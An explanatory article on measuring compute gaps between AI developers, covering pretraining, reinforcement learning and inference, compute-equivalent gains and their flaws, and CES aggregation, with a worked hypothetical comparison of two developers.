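# Combining Pretraining, Reinforcement-Learning and Inference Compute into One Effective-Compute Gap

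## The three stages of compute and the question of combining them

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build and run an AI model. Developers of large language models use it mainly for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer updates it based on whether it succeeds; and inference, which is running the finished model. One developer rarely leads another by the same factor in all three. For example, it might use three times as much compute for pretraining and ten times as much for RL, and stating its lead as a single figure requires deciding how to combine those factors. Such a figure is usually expressed in effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed reference method would need to match a system's performance.

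Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

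An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one OOM above 10^25. Smaller factors are fractions of an OOM. A factor of 3 is about 0.48 OOMs, because 10^0.48 is roughly 3. When factors multiply, their OOMs add.

### What happens in each stage

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives "chocolate" some probability after the first three words, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69. If the probability is one tenth, the loss is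 2.30. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on a sample of the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for each correct token.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what a model can do comes from pretraining. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

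RL is the most prominent of those techniques and is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a computer program, a checker marks the result, and the training algorithm makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, gives the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% when RL began to 71% after 8,000 RL steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

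For a long time RL used only a small share of training compute. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. By 2025 the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute catches up within months.

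Unlike pretraining and RL compute, the developer spends inference compute again each time the model is used. Per-query inference compute is what the system spends on one problem, and more of it improves answers by letting the model reason at greater length or make several attempts. Fleet inference compute is the total across all users, and it determines how many people or automated workers the developer can serve. Early reasoning models show that per-query compute can grow a lot while training compute barely changes. In the example in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the added RL raised training compute to about 1.01 times that of the base model, but the chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, became about 30 times longer.

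### Why each tenfold increase buys a similar step

The regularity behind most comparisons of compute is the scaling law. For pretraining it takes the form

$$L = k\,C^{-\kappa}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute, $k$ a constant and $\kappa$ a small number, the scaling exponent. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) credits laws of this kind with making progress forecastable. Suppose for illustration that $\kappa$ is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 0.89, so a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. The steps shrink, but slowly, and over two or three OOMs they look about equal. The useful consequence is that ratios matter and absolute amounts do not: going from 10 units of compute to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200.

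Measures of capability behave similarly if their scale has no upper limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws capability against the logarithm of training compute as a straight line. It suggests measuring capability with either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete. A raw benchmark percentage is unsuitable because it cannot exceed 100.

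*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the percentage with an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(c - d)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $c$ is the capability of the model, $d$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha$ the steepness of the curve. Say that each OOM of compute adds 1.5 to the quantity inside $\sigma$. A model that starts at 5% then goes to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% with successive tenfold increases. The same step in capability is worth 32 points in the middle of the range and 13 near either end.

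RL runs also level off because the model's performance approaches a ceiling, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found by fitting S-shaped curves to performance in runs of up to 100,000 hours of processor time. Larger models have higher ceilings, while some choices in the training recipe change how quickly a run nears the ceiling but barely change its height. A developer close to the ceiling gains little from ten times more RL compute, even if the benchmark still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

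### Effective compute

Two developers with equal budgets can get different results, because one has better algorithms or data. Effective compute puts both advantages on one scale:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using a method that needs a quarter of the compute the reference method needs for the same result. The developer's effective compute is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is how much a rival using the reference method would need to match the result. The factor of 4 is the method's compute-equivalent gain.

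The efficiency term has grown very large. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would halve fifteen times in ten years, a reduction of 4.5 OOMs. This is consistent with the figure of more than four OOMs in a decade that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites from earlier literature.

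The definition assumes that a better method has the same effect as more compute, which does not always hold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model reaches a known level of performance with very little compute. Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI's newsletter, that this does not make higher levels of performance possible, as actually multiplying the compute budget would.

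Some authors also use "effective compute" for a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, multiplies efficiency by the stock of chips running automated researchers and expresses the product in researcher-equivalents. This measures how much work a developer can get done, whereas comparing two systems on the same problem measures the quality of their work.

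### Developers A and B

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have equally good algorithms. A uses 30 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for RL, while B uses 10 and 1. A also uses five times as much inference compute per query as B. These figures, and all calculations based on them, are made up for illustration.

| Stage | A | B | Stage ratio (A ÷ B) | Ratio in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 |
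| RL | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Inference, per query | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |

The inference row uses a much smaller unit than the other two rows, so only its ratio can be compared with theirs. A is ahead in every row. How far ahead depends on how one uses the last two columns, and people use "adding up" the stages to mean at least three different operations.

The simplest method is to add FLOPs. A's training total is then 40 units and B's is 11, a ratio of 3.6. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, no longer in force, counted compute this way, and Epoch AI does the same in its estimates of training compute. The sum is a fair measure of the resources used in training but a poor guide to performance, because it gives a FLOP of RL the same value as a FLOP of pretraining. As a counterexample, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o.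 The extra training likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the two models' totals are nearly equal. Yet o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50%. The compute figures are Epoch AI's guesses, and part of the improvement came from longer reasoning at inference, which a sum of training FLOPs leaves out.

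The sum also depends mostly on the largest stage. If A had used only 1 unit on RL, as B did, the ratio of totals would fall from 3.6 to 2.8, so A's tenfold lead in RL has little effect on it.

Adding OOMs treats the stages more evenly. The last column of the table sums to 2.18, and ten to that power is about 150, which is also 3 × 10 × 5 because adding OOMs is equivalent to multiplying ratios. The method is appealing because it fits the pattern of equal steps for each tenfold increase. But that pattern holds within a stage. It does not establish that an OOM of RL is worth as much as an OOM of pretraining, or that A's extra RL helps by the same amount whatever the strength of the underlying model. Using 150 as the combined gap assumes both. If an OOM of RL or inference helps less than an OOM of pretraining, the ratio for that stage has to be reduced before multiplying.

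Adding benchmark points means measuring how much each lead raises a test score and summing the gains. This gives wrong answers even under assumptions that favour multiplying. On the S-shaped curve from above, if an OOM in any stage is worth the same 1.5 and B scores 50%, giving B each of A's leads separately would raise its score by 17 points for pretraining, 32 for RL and 24 for inference. These gains sum to 73 points, which would put B at an impossible 123%, whereas all three leads together take B to 96%.

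On a harder benchmark, where B starts at 5%, the error reverses. The separate gains sum to 26 points, which would put B at about 30%, but the leads together bring it to 57%. The same advantages look like substitutes on the easy test, where they are worth less together than the sum of their separate gains, and like complements on the hard one, where they are worth more. Anyone claiming that RL and pretraining reinforce each other, or crowd each other out, therefore needs to check where the scores lie along the curve.

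### A gap of 3 or a gap of 150

Reporting pretraining alone avoids the problem of combining the stages but can miss gains from the later ones. It makes A's lead 3, as does treating the stages as a chain in which the smallest ratio sets the limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rose from 127 to 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that rise to RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, by the figures that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. The scores cannot separate the effect of RL from that of the longer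 reasoning that came with it, so they show that something beyond pretraining mattered a great deal, but not how much each contributed.

The stage that matters most also changes over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Comparing pretraining alone would have understated progress in the earlier period, and today it might overstate the position of a developer with a strong base model and little RL.

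A's lead in time depends just as heavily on the reading. Ho's personal best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If B improved at this tenfold rate with its spending unchanged, and the rate applied to the whole gap, B would reach A's present level in about six months for a gap of 3 and about 26 months for a gap of 150. A would have moved on by then, so these times show how far behind B is, not when it would overtake A.

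B could also close some parts of the gap faster than others by spending more. If B has the chips and its model makes good use of longer reasoning, it can immediately match A's inference compute on an important problem, which reduces the gap from 150 to 30. B has to train a new model to remove the factor of 3 in pretraining.

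## How a compute-equivalent gain is measured

To shrink a stage ratio before multiplying, one has to know how much pretraining the extra RL or inference is worth. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which was the factor of 4 in the earlier example of a more efficient training method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a finished model without training a new one, such as teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and picking the best. These techniques help on different tests, so their gains are hard to compare directly, as with ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a knowledge quiz. The CEG puts the gains in the same unit by estimating how much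 extra pretraining would have produced each one.

### The four steps

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach $p^*$.
4. Divide. The CEG is $C'/C$.

Training has to be compute-optimal throughout, meaning that the developer splits the compute budget between model size and training data to get the best performance. Otherwise $C$ is more than the minimum compute needed to reach $p$, and part of the ratio comes from wasted compute.

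Step 3 is the difficult one, because few people will train a much larger model just to measure its performance. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the CEG. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned (trained further on a small specialised dataset) to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so matching Toolformer without the tools would take more than that, and the CEG is above 20.

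### A conversion by hand

If the published results include the unenhanced model at more than one size, a line through its scores gives a point estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues use this method for verifiers, among other cases. A language model writes many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be right. A developer can train the verifier on whether each final answer was correct or, in process-based verification, on human marks for every step of the reasoning. Switching to process-based verification added about 8 points to the score.

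With the verifier trained on final answers, using about 200 times more pretraining compute had raised the score from 52% to 72%, or 20 points. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor, then

$$\text{CEG} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The same sum can be done in OOMs. A factor of 200 is 2.3 OOMs, so 20 points over that range is 8.7 points per OOM, and 8 points is worth 0.92 OOMs. In general,

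$$\text{CEG} = R^{\Delta/D}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of points the enhancement adds and $D$ the number of points the unenhanced model gains when its compute grows by a factor $R$.

Because the score gain is in the exponent, small errors in a score cause large errors in the CEG. A true gain of 6 points would give a CEG of 5, and a gain of 10 would give 14. The line is also based on only two models, although the paper's appendix specifies at least three sizes for fitting a curve.

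The uncertainty is much greater when the gain exceeds the range of the data. LATS is a program that lets a model try actions, reflect on failures and search among alternatives. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several facts, it scored 71 where a simpler agent scored 32. The only data on the effect of compute was the 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Davidson and colleagues guess differ tenfold in training compute. The formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the gap had been 12 points, the result would have been about 1,800, and if it had been 18, about 150. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate very uncertain.

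### What the 2023 survey found

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute for fine-tuning was usually below 1% of the original training compute. These estimates are for GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models of that period, and are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives a selection.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, share of training compute | Inference cost, multiple of original |
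|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | above 13 on open-ended questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompting | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS | above 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based verification | about 8, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |
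| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, above 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

The cost columns leave out labour. Process-based verification needed 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The CEG also leaves out inference, so the same column lists a verifier that multiplies the compute needed for every answer by 200 and a fine-tuning run that adds none. The extra inference compute hardly matters to a developer that wants to show a capability once, but it could determine whether the enhancement is usable for one with millions of users.

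Most of these gains are also limited to certain tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help on all of them. Toolformer's CEG for translation was 1, meaning no gain, even though one of its tools was a translator. Suppose developer B, with 10 units of pretraining compute, adopts process-based verification at a CEG of 8, and A does not. B then has 80 units of effective pretraining compute on mathematics problems, against A's 30, but still has 10 on translation. That puts B ahead by a factor of 2.7 on mathematics and behind by a factor of 3 on translation, so a CEG should always be stated with its task.

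### Extra compute needed or compute saved

The definition above holds compute fixed and measures how much more the old method would need to match the new method's performance. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is equally valid to hold performance fixed and measure how much less compute the new method needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses this second definition.

The two measurements agree if the enhancement is worth the same factor of compute at every scale. Let $P_0(C)$ be the performance of the old method with compute $C$, and $P_1(C)$ that of the new one. If $P_1(C) = P_0(gC)$ for every $C$, with $g$ constant, the old method needs $g$ times as much compute to match the new one, and the new method needs $1/g$ as much to match the old one. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the two curves are parallel and lie $\log g$ apart horizontally.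 If they are not parallel, that distance depends on the performance level.

The two definitions can give different CEGs. Suppose A has a new method that B lacks. With 30 units of compute, the old method scores 40 and the new one scores 50. Each OOM of compute adds 10 points to the old method's score and 15 to the new one's. The old method would need ten times as much compute to score 50, so the CEG is 10 under the first definition. The new method would score 40 with 4.6 times less compute, so the CEG is 4.6 under the second.

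The gap between the developers also depends on the reference method. B, with 10 units of compute and the old method, scores about 35. Measured in units of the old method, A has 300 units of effective compute and B has 10, a 30-fold lead. With the new method, matching B's score would take 3.1 units, and A has 30, so the lead is just under 10-fold. Both figures describe the same two systems, so a statement of effective compute is incomplete without the reference method. Variation in CEGs with scale can lead two careful people to report different numbers for one improvement, and in real systems it matters most when several improvements are stacked.

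### Where the measure breaks down

Several of the known problems come from the $D$ in the exponent, the amount the baseline gains from more compute. If the verifier's gain stays at 8 points and the compute factor at 200, the CEG is 8 when $D$ is 20 points, 69 when it is 10, and about 4,800 when it is 5. The enhancement is equally good in all three cases, and only the benefit of extra pretraining has changed. A flat baseline therefore produces a huge CEG, which Davidson and colleagues warn may show only that "additional training compute doesn't improve performance".

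Their own estimates include Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text and combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer. The line fit gives the combination a CEG of 6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1,200,000 on the harder MATH benchmark. They consider gains as large as the MATH figure implausible and attribute them to fitting a straight line.

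The formula fails in the opposite direction when larger models do worse. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, a model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion, so the fitted line slopes down. Step-by-step prompting improved the score, but the formula gave it a CEG of 0.05, which wrongly implies that the prompt made the model much worse.

The second problem is a poorly trained baseline. Google trained its largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, on too little text for its size. A better-trained model would have scored higher, which would have made pretraining look more valuable and step-by-step prompting less so. Davidson and colleagues checked this by repeating the estimate with Anthropic models that they expected to be closer to optimal. On the seven benchmarks they tried, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 except on AQuA, compared with more than 9 on many of the original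 benchmarks. Part of the drop is because fewer of the new benchmarks involved mathematics or symbols. The correction is still large, and they could make it only because step-by-step prompting was popular enough for someone to have published a second set of results.

Poor settings can have the same effect as too little data. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, was much worse for language models than the more elaborate Adam. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later work found only a small difference once the simple algorithm had the right settings. Any CEG measured against a poorly tuned baseline has this problem, which is hard to detect from a published table.

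Selection also raises CEG estimates. The inventors of a technique choose which benchmarks to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it favours their work. The 2023 procedure added to this effect by keeping the highest CEG among the valid pairs of models on each benchmark, unless there was a specific reason to reject it. InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has a CEG above 3,900 when people judge how well it does so, but it shows no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

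Some tasks have no baseline, because a model that cannot run code or open a web page will not learn to do so from more pretraining. Step 3 then has no answer, so Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the agent programs they reviewed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, extends the objection to reasoning, learning from human feedback and models that handle images, arguing that these are not really quantifiable as efficiency. The objection is fair for tools, but it seems too strong for reasoning, which raises scores on tests that ordinary models also take.

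The same post describes a risk of double counting. A company might run its chips at 60% of their rated speed, buy more chips, and see the figure drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60% and may record a gain of 1.5. But the company already counts the new chips in its physical compute at the old 60% rate, so multiplying that compute by 1.5 counts the same FLOPs twice. If A calculates its lead from its engineers' list of improvements and B calculates from chips and results, the two figures are not comparable.

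### Better curves and controlled experiments

The most common improvement since 2023 is to replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits such a curve to benchmark scores and pretraining compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the compute of the model without reasoning. The ratio was around 10 for early reasoning models.

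The estimated gain depends substantially on the shape of the curve. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, extending a straight line drawn from 50% to 82% would assume 32 points per OOM, and so would estimate the next 13 points as a 2.5x compute gain instead of 10x.

An S-shaped curve still has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls metrics "meek" if they eventually stop responding even to exponential differences in compute, and it counts benchmark scores among them. On the same curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 35 times more compute. Nine more correct answers on a 1,000-question test would therefore count as a CEG of about 35, and a few errors in the answer key could erase that gain.

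Scores away from the ceiling are noisy too. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, for models ranging from GPT-Neo, which scored 6%, to GPT-4. Four papers had reported GPT-4's score as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, and they averaged the four. At the steepness of their fitted curve, the difference between 67% and 87% corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute.

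Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more training compute, so a curve fitted through the series overstates how much pretraining compute improves performance. This makes the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning come out too low. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, and also notes that a large CEG can correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text.

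Only controlled experiments separate these causes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, define the CEG of a training algorithm as the compute of a baseline model divided by that of an equally good but more efficient one, and test several algorithms in small models at two sizes. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers trained a 3.6-million-parameter model, changed one component at a time, adjusted the learning rate for each version, and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Rotary position encoding, which tells the model where each word is in the text, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05. These figures are far more trustworthy than those in the 2023 survey, though they apply to a tiny model and to pretraining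 loss. The researchers also found that the advantage of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29 when they measured it at a lower loss.

The estimated gain from a single technique depends heavily on how it is measured. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few specialised parts of the network process each word. DeepSeek-V3, which uses this design, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which does not, took 30.8 million and performed no better. The ratio is 11, but the two models also differ in training data, chips and other algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues prefer 7, from a comparison in which both models used the same compute per word. After reviewing several such comparisons, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of at most 2.

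Progress across a whole field can be measured in the same way, by tracking how much compute successive models need to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that this compute falls by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable because it rests on so few models. With compute held fixed, it finds that capability rises by 0.4 units a year on its scale. Annual rates calculated from short intervals are especially misleading. A fivefold difference between two models released a month apart becomes a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

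### How far to trust the number

Davidson and colleagues admit most of these problems but still defend the measure. They think experiments can identify the worst cases, such as a flat baseline, so that researchers can correct or drop them. They also argue that many uncertain estimates are informative when taken together, and that theirs show cheap enhancements matching one or two OOMs of extra pretraining compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defends effective compute on similar grounds. It concedes that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, but keeps it partly because major AI labs use it in planning.

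The argument for relying on aggregates is only partly convincing. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but undertrained baselines and favorable benchmarks mostly inflate the CEG, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. The re-estimate for step-by-step prompting suggests that the inflation could be a factor of five or more.

As noted for distillation, cheaper access to old capabilities need not bring new ones, and the same applies to any CEG. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which reaching 50% gets cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. Step 3 guards against this if the enhanced model scores higher than any existing model, because the gain then can't be just a cheaper way to reach an old result. But in that case, no larger model exists to check the estimate against.

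Lifland and colleagues, who set out to extend the 2023 estimates, concluded that the measure "has serious flaws". They see some value in it for small changes, but recommend tracking raw performance over long periods. One of their reasons is that the question in step 3 becomes vague as the factor grows. It is clear what training the old method with twice the compute means. With 10,000 times the compute, a developer would have to change the data, the architecture and the training settings to make the run work at all, and nobody has settled which of those changes still count as the old method. A's leads of 3, 10 and 5 over B are small enough for the question to make sense at each stage, provided that models of neighbouring sizes exist to fit the curve. Applying step 3 to their product, 150, would mean estimating how B's recipe behaves at more than two OOMs beyond its present budget.

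## Adding, multiplying and bottlenecks in one formula

A's lead of 150 comes from multiplying its three stage ratios. Adding them or letting the smallest one set the limit gives a much lower figure. These look like unrelated methods, but one formula from economics contains all three. It is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which describes how inputs such as labour and machinery combine into output. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Applied to stage ratios, it is

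$$G = \left(\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $r_i$ is the ratio for stage $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one stage can stand in for another, and $G$ is the combined gap.

The formula raises each ratio to the power $\rho$, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power $1/\rho$. $G$ is therefore a kind of average and always lies between the smallest ratio and the largest. The large ratios dominate when $\rho$ is high. A negative $\rho$ turns large ratios into small fractions, so the smallest ratio counts most.

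Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, instead of $\rho$. Inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The boundary, $\sigma = 1$, corresponds to $\rho = 0$.

### From adding to a strict bottleneck

At $\rho = 1$ the exponents equal 1, so $G$ is a weighted sum. With equal weights, A's lead is (3 + 10 + 5)/3 = 6.

At $\rho = 0$ the formula breaks down, because it contains $1/\rho$, but it approaches a definite value as $\rho$ shrinks. For small $\rho$, $r^\rho = e^{\rho \ln r}$ is close to $1 + \rho \ln r$. The weighted average is then about $1 + \rho \sum w_i \ln r_i$, and raising that to the power $1/\rho$ gives

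$$G \to e^{\sum w_i \ln r_i} = r_1^{w_1}\, r_2^{w_2}\, r_3^{w_3}$$

This is the product of the ratios, each raised to its weight. Economists call it the Cobb-Douglas function. For A and B it is the cube root of 150, or about 5.3.

As $\rho$ goes to minus infinity, the smallest ratio takes over. Call it $m$ and move it outside the brackets:

$$G = m\left(\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{r_i}{m}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

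Every ratio above $m$ now appears as a number greater than 1 raised to a very large negative power, so its term goes to 0. The weight of the smallest ratio remains, but raising it to the power $1/\rho$ brings it close to 1. $G$ therefore approaches $m$, which is 3.

| $\rho$ | Rule | A's lead, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding | 6 |
| near 0 | Multiplying | 5.3 |
| −1 | Partial bottleneck | 4.7 |
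| minus infinity | Strict bottleneck | 3 |

The formula's results span only a factor of two from adding to a strict bottleneck, and the plain product of 150 is far outside that range. The product gives each stage ratio an exponent of 1, so the exponents sum to 3, whereas the weights in the formula sum to 1. If A had three times as much compute as B in every stage, the formula would make A's lead 3 at any value of $\rho$, while the plain product would make it 27.

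### Adding FLOPs

The ratio of 3.6 between A's and B's total training FLOPs is the $\rho = 1$ rule applied to the two training stages, with weights equal to each stage's share of B's budget:

$$\frac{10}{11}\times 3 + \frac{1}{11}\times 10 = \frac{40}{11} \approx 3.6$$

RL gets a weight of 9% because it made up 9% of B's total compute, a share unrelated to how much RL helps. With equal weights, the same two ratios would average 6.5.

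Inference cannot simply join this sum, because its cost recurs with every query, and adding it to training requires knowing how many queries the model will answer. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, make this calculation for developers who want the cheapest model of a given quality. They count six operations per parameter for each token of training text and two for each token the model processes in use. The lifetime cost of a model with $N$ parameters is then

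$$6ND_{\text{tr}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

where $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the amount of training text and $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the total use. In their example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text, to the same quality, would save 17% of the total. The saving depends on the forecast, because the smaller model costs more to train and earns that back only through use.

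For A and B, suppose both answer the same number of queries, and let $u$ be the total compute B spends answering them. The ratio of lifetime compute is

$$\frac{40 + 5u}{11 + u}$$

This is 3.6 when nobody uses the models, 4.3 when $u$ is 11, and close to 5 when $u$ is very large. A's measured lead would grow with its popularity even though neither system's answers had changed. A lifetime total is useful for comparing costs, but comparing quality requires keeping per-query inference separate. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting one budget for training and another for each query, then looking for the model size, amount of training text and number of attempts that perform best within both.

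### The unit of the gap

Arguments about adding and multiplying often confuse how easily stages replace one another with what a combined gap is measured in. A gap of 5 could mean that B needs five times as much pretraining compute, with its other stages unchanged, or five times as much compute in every stage.

Suppose that an OOM of RL is worth $a$ OOMs of pretraining and an OOM of per-query inference is worth $b$. The stage weights are then 1, $a$ and $b$. If the stages multiply, the gap in units of pretraining alone is

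$$G_{\text{pre}} = r_P \, r_R^{\,a} \, r_I^{\,b}$$

with $r_P$, $r_R$ and $r_I$ the ratios for pretraining, RL and inference. Now let B scale all three stages by the same factor $t$. This is worth $t \cdot t^a \cdot t^b = t^{1+a+b}$ in pretraining units. B catches up when that equals $G_{\text{pre}}$, so the gap in units of all stages scaled together is

$$G_{\text{all}} = G_{\text{pre}}^{\,1/(1+a+b)}$$

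If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the same lead is a gap of 150 in the first unit and 150^(1/3), or 5.3, in the second. If both were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, the gaps would be 21 and 4.6.

The same relation gives the weights for the CES formula, which are 1, $a$ and $b$ each divided by their sum. Equal weights therefore assume that an OOM helps equally in every stage.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use a unit of the second kind. They trained models to play video games, where scores are a poor measure of skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a model needs some ability to aim and dodge to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach that score. As this minimum rises, model size and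 the amount of play grow together. Intrinsic performance follows a smooth law across several games, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and in a toy task of recognising handwritten digits.

The choice of unit also determines how much the choice of rule matters. With equal weights, B could match A through pretraining alone if it scaled pretraining by a factor $X$ satisfying

$$X^{\rho} = 3^{\rho} + 10^{\rho} + 5^{\rho} - 2$$

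The 2 stands for RL and inference, which stay at B's level.

| $\rho$ | All stages scaled together | Pretraining alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| near 0 | 5.3 | 150 |
| −0.2 | 5.2 | about 10,000 |
| −1 | 4.7 | no amount is enough |
| minus infinity | 3 | no amount is enough |

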